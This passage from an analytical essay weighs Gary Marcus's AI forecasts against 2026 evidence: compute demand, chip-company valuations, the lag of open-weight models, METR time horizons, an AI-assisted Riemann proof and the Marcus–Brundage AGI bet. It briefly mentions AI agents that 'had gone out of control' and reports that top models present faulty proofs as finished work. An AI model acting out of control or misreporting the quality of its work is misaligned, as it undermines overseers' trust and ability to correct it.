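The common reply to that fear rests on an argument by the economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 he observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became cheap enough for many new purposes. The same could happen with AI. If better methods cut the computing power needed for each task to a tenth, total demand for computing power halves if people run five times as many tasks, but doubles if they run twenty times as many. The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices.

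Buyers have so far responded strongly to falling prices. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025, even though the price of a given level of AI ability was falling. In the spring, demand for its coding tool Claude Code was so high that the service often broke down. The extra cost of short-term computing power also suggests that chips were scarce, the opposite of what Marcus had feared for Nvidia.

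This evidence has limits. Anthropic is only one company, and it grew unusually fast. Its models also became much more capable, so customers might have used them more even at the old prices, whereas Jevons's argument is about the effect of lower prices. Marcus raised another problem in November, when he wrote that Nvidia had been "effectively subsidizing" some of the companies that buy its chips. If a seller lends its customers the money to buy, its sales overstate what those customers would buy on their own.

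OpenAI's recent figures are also worrying. If its prices fell in the autumn while its revenue stayed flat, usage grew just enough to offset the cuts. The extra usage would keep chips busy but bring in no extra money to pay for them.

Nvidia's shares fell again in the autumn of 2026. They had already dropped from their October record when the chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after a personal scandal. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reported that they opened 12% to 14% lower on 12 November and then recovered part of the loss. The company's value fell below $4 trillion but remained above its level before the DeepSeek panic, about $3.5 trillion.

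The causes are hard to separate. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang's Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) attributed the earlier fall to wider doubts about the value of AI companies. But EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reported that Nvidia lost 12.75% in the five trading days to 13 November while the main American share indexes rose. Much of that week's loss therefore probably came from trouble at Nvidia itself. None of these reports attributed the falls to a model that needed fewer chips.

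### Marcus's reckoning in November 2026

Marcus had originally compared only OpenAI to WeWork, the office-rental company, but on 13 October he extended the comparison to all the leading AI companies. Besides the price wars, he cited the legal risk from AI agents that had gone out of control and an appeals court ruling against the use of copyrighted works for training. He found it harder and harder to see how the companies could deserve the valuations they wanted.

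A month later, on 13 November, he said that prices were lower, competition was stronger and "profits remain elusive", much as he had warned in 2023. But he admitted he had been wrong about timing, since inflated valuations had "persisted a *lot* longer than I expected". He thought the end might now be near. Over six months Nvidia had lost 29% of its value, the software and cloud company Oracle 35%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 54%, which looked to him "like a bubble popping".

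He also wrote that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would now "count themselves lucky if they get $1.5T". Less than a week later, Anthropic raised $81 billion at a valuation of almost exactly $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering in history. By the end of its first day of trading, it was worth about $1.75 trillion. In March 2025, two months after the essay, investors had valued it at $61.5 billion.

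WeWork's valuation collapsed in 2019 after the company published its accounts and investors saw how much it was losing. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares after it published its accounts, so the comparison with WeWork suits OpenAI better. OpenAI has large losses and trouble raising money, and it has postponed its share offering to 2027. But it also has more than 100 million paying subscribers, and lower fundraising targets are much less serious than a collapse in valuation.

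In November, Marcus relied too heavily on share prices. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, and an election or a scandal can change their minds. Investors took fright over DeepSeek in January 2025, then decided they had been wrong. They may also have been wrong to drive share prices down in 2026, or to value Anthropic's shares so highly.

Marcus's argument about costs was stronger. He cited a report that the Claude 5.5 family of models had cost $10 billion to develop, and argued that such spending leaves little room for profit when competition is strong. But a cost that high also keeps most potential rivals out of the market. It threatens Anthropic's profits mainly if a follower can build a nearly equal model for far less, and soon enough to take customers who would have paid for Claude.

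## What tests of the models show

Open-weight models usually match the leading models' scores on general tests within two to six months, about as Marcus expected. They do much worse on research mathematics. His prediction that progress would become more incremental looked right in August 2025 but looks wrong now. Models still hallucinate. His bet against AGI has almost thirteen months left to run.

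### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag was the time between the two dates. An earlier Epoch AI study had found a lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

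"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it won at least 5% of the comparisons. When they required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had come out five months earlier.

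*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how far models lagged on the day their weights came out. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind six months earlier, so R1 was not the moment when open models caught up. Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the best open model, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows every day until the next release, which is one reason Raschka's release-day figures tend to be lower than Epoch AI's average.

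Both measures probably understate how far open models lag. Companies can tune a model to public benchmarks, and leading companies do not release some of their best models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, analyzed 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

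In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI on research mathematics, found a much wider gap. Its third test had ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Five systems had 24 hours each and no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none. Reviewers judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from ten months earlier. Raschka, by contrast, put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its release.

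First Proof tested only one open-weight model, and the same model can do much better or worse with different software around it. But long proofs may reveal a difference between models that short questions don't, because errors accumulate. On a 50-step proof, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed 61% of the time, compared with 8% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. The leading model may therefore be worth far more than its rivals for long and difficult work, even if it is only slightly more reliable at each step.

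A short lag also matters more when progress is fast. The nonprofit METR evaluates AI models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. If horizons double every D months, the leading model can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as a model L months behind can. For a four-month lag, that factor is about 1.5 if horizons double every seven months and about 2.2 if they double every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate.

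This is only an illustration, because it combines a lag from Epoch AI's index with doubling times from METR's software tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data for the lag as well, and found a lag of 4.4 months and a factor of 1.74. Marcus can therefore be right that leads last only months, even as a lead of the same length becomes more valuable.

### Leads between countries and between companies

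The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, since some American models, such as Amazon's Ergo, are open-weight and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. Among open-weight models, China's best is about three months ahead of America's best by Raschka's count. But in data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

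That lag may be growing. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) relayed a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that the gap had widened over time. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would still be consistent with Marcus's "months", but not with a tie.

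China is much further behind in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment at one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, to estimate its power capacity and, from that, how many chips it could run. They estimated that its computing power was equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

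These figures give some support to Marcus's complaint that Brundage oversold the quantity of hardware. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a follower with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power would need about 23 months to catch up. Chinese companies have needed about a third of that time, so they must be making up the difference in other ways, such as distillation or better methods. The comparison is rough, because the largest data centers are newer than many of the models, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia's chips.

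Leads among American companies have been even shorter. On 28 October 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its Intelligence Index, although only selected users could try it. By 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, so Google had led for less than three weeks. Such short leads are very close to what Marcus predicted. But the same three companies hold the top places, which he would not have expected if anyone could copy them.

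### Whether progress became more incremental

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it seemed to confirm Marcus's prediction of "more incremental" advances. According to METR figures posted at the time in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, only 25% longer than the 1 hour 50 minutes of the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than in earlier years but had not included any very large jumps.

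Small improvements add up quickly when they are frequent. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, so at that pace it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had instead reached up to 27 hours.

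The exact horizons are uncertain, partly because METR has added longer and harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the newest figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

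Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that models' time horizons go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth in the early years therefore looks more impressive than it was. This does not affect the growth since March 2025, which all took place above 30 minutes.

Even people who expected fast progress had trouble judging its speed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts were much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess.

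METR also ran a small experiment that doesn't depend on time horizons, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly given either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Each had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. This is a large gain for four months, but the experiment covered only one task.

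Progress may also be speeding up because AI now helps to develop AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If it is right, Marcus was wrong about incremental progress. A company that keeps its best models for its own research might also lengthen its lead.

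### The Riemann hypothesis and Marcus's reply

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns prime numbers. Roughly one in ln x of the numbers around a large number x is prime. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n differs from the total expected at that rate by little more than the square root of n. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

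Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it did not mean that AGI had arrived. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided Claude for months, and they had relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus doubted that these would help much in biology or business. He compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which amazed people but did not lead to much outside chess.

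Marcus is right about Alpöge's guidance, but AI can do a good deal of research mathematics without such guidance. The systems in First Proof's test worked alone, and people judged their proofs, though the problems were far smaller than the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus can also claim some credit for the proof, because Lean is a symbolic system of the kind he has long wanted to combine with neural networks.

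The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and does many other kinds of work. Models have also improved at tasks very different from mathematics. Epoch AI tested their reasoning about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly, and scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

Marcus's best argument is about verification. Questions about furniture have right answers, and programmers can run a program to see whether it works. When answers can be checked like this, developers can train a model by rewarding success, as DeepSeek did with R1. This is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's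 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

Marcus had been less certain in October, when OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the new system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might have no use outside mathematics. He complained that OpenAI had revealed too little about its methods for anyone to tell which.

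### Hallucinations and other errors

How often a model makes false statements depends partly on how often it declines to answer. First Proof therefore deducted points for wrong solutions, to encourage systems to leave blank any problem they could not solve. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a system should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. GPT-6 Astra still submitted ten solutions and got only seven right, and every submission from the Kimi K3 system contained major errors.

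Reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, although models cited earlier work much better than before. The results show that the best models still present faulty work as finished, even when they lose points for it. To that extent Marcus was right that reliability problems would persist. The results don't measure how often models invent facts in everyday use, because the problems were unusually hard and a poor citation may only omit earlier work.

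### AGI by the end of 2027

Marcus's bet with Brundage is the most precise version of his prediction about AGI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they chose ten tasks in December 2024 and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage should be at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000).

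Most adults could do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Writing a legal brief without invented cases takes an expert. Four tasks are at the limit of human ability. AI must write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement, and it must convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage can win only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so even if AI can convert the proofs, it must also do at least one of the other three.

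In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published on 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That claim is now hard to defend for the task of converting proofs into formal ones. That same month, Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. The bet differs in requiring success on all 20 papers in a set from different areas of mathematics, but most papers are far shorter than either of these proofs.

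The coding task is further from settled. It requires AI to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner described using Claude to translate a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. But Claude had the original program to work from and an expert to supervise it. METR's 27-hour horizon is also weak evidence for this task, because a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable.

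Early in the bet, 54 forecasters on Metaculus's page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Some people now expect AGI much sooner than those odds suggest. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by a naive extrapolation, AI might be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Elon Musk predicted in August that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus replied that Musk had made much the same prediction in 2024 for the end of 2025.

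Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047. They answered before most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs, and their milestone is stricter than the bet's, which allows two failures. But even the top of the AI Futures Project's range, 65%, is well below the 91% that would justify Brundage's odds.
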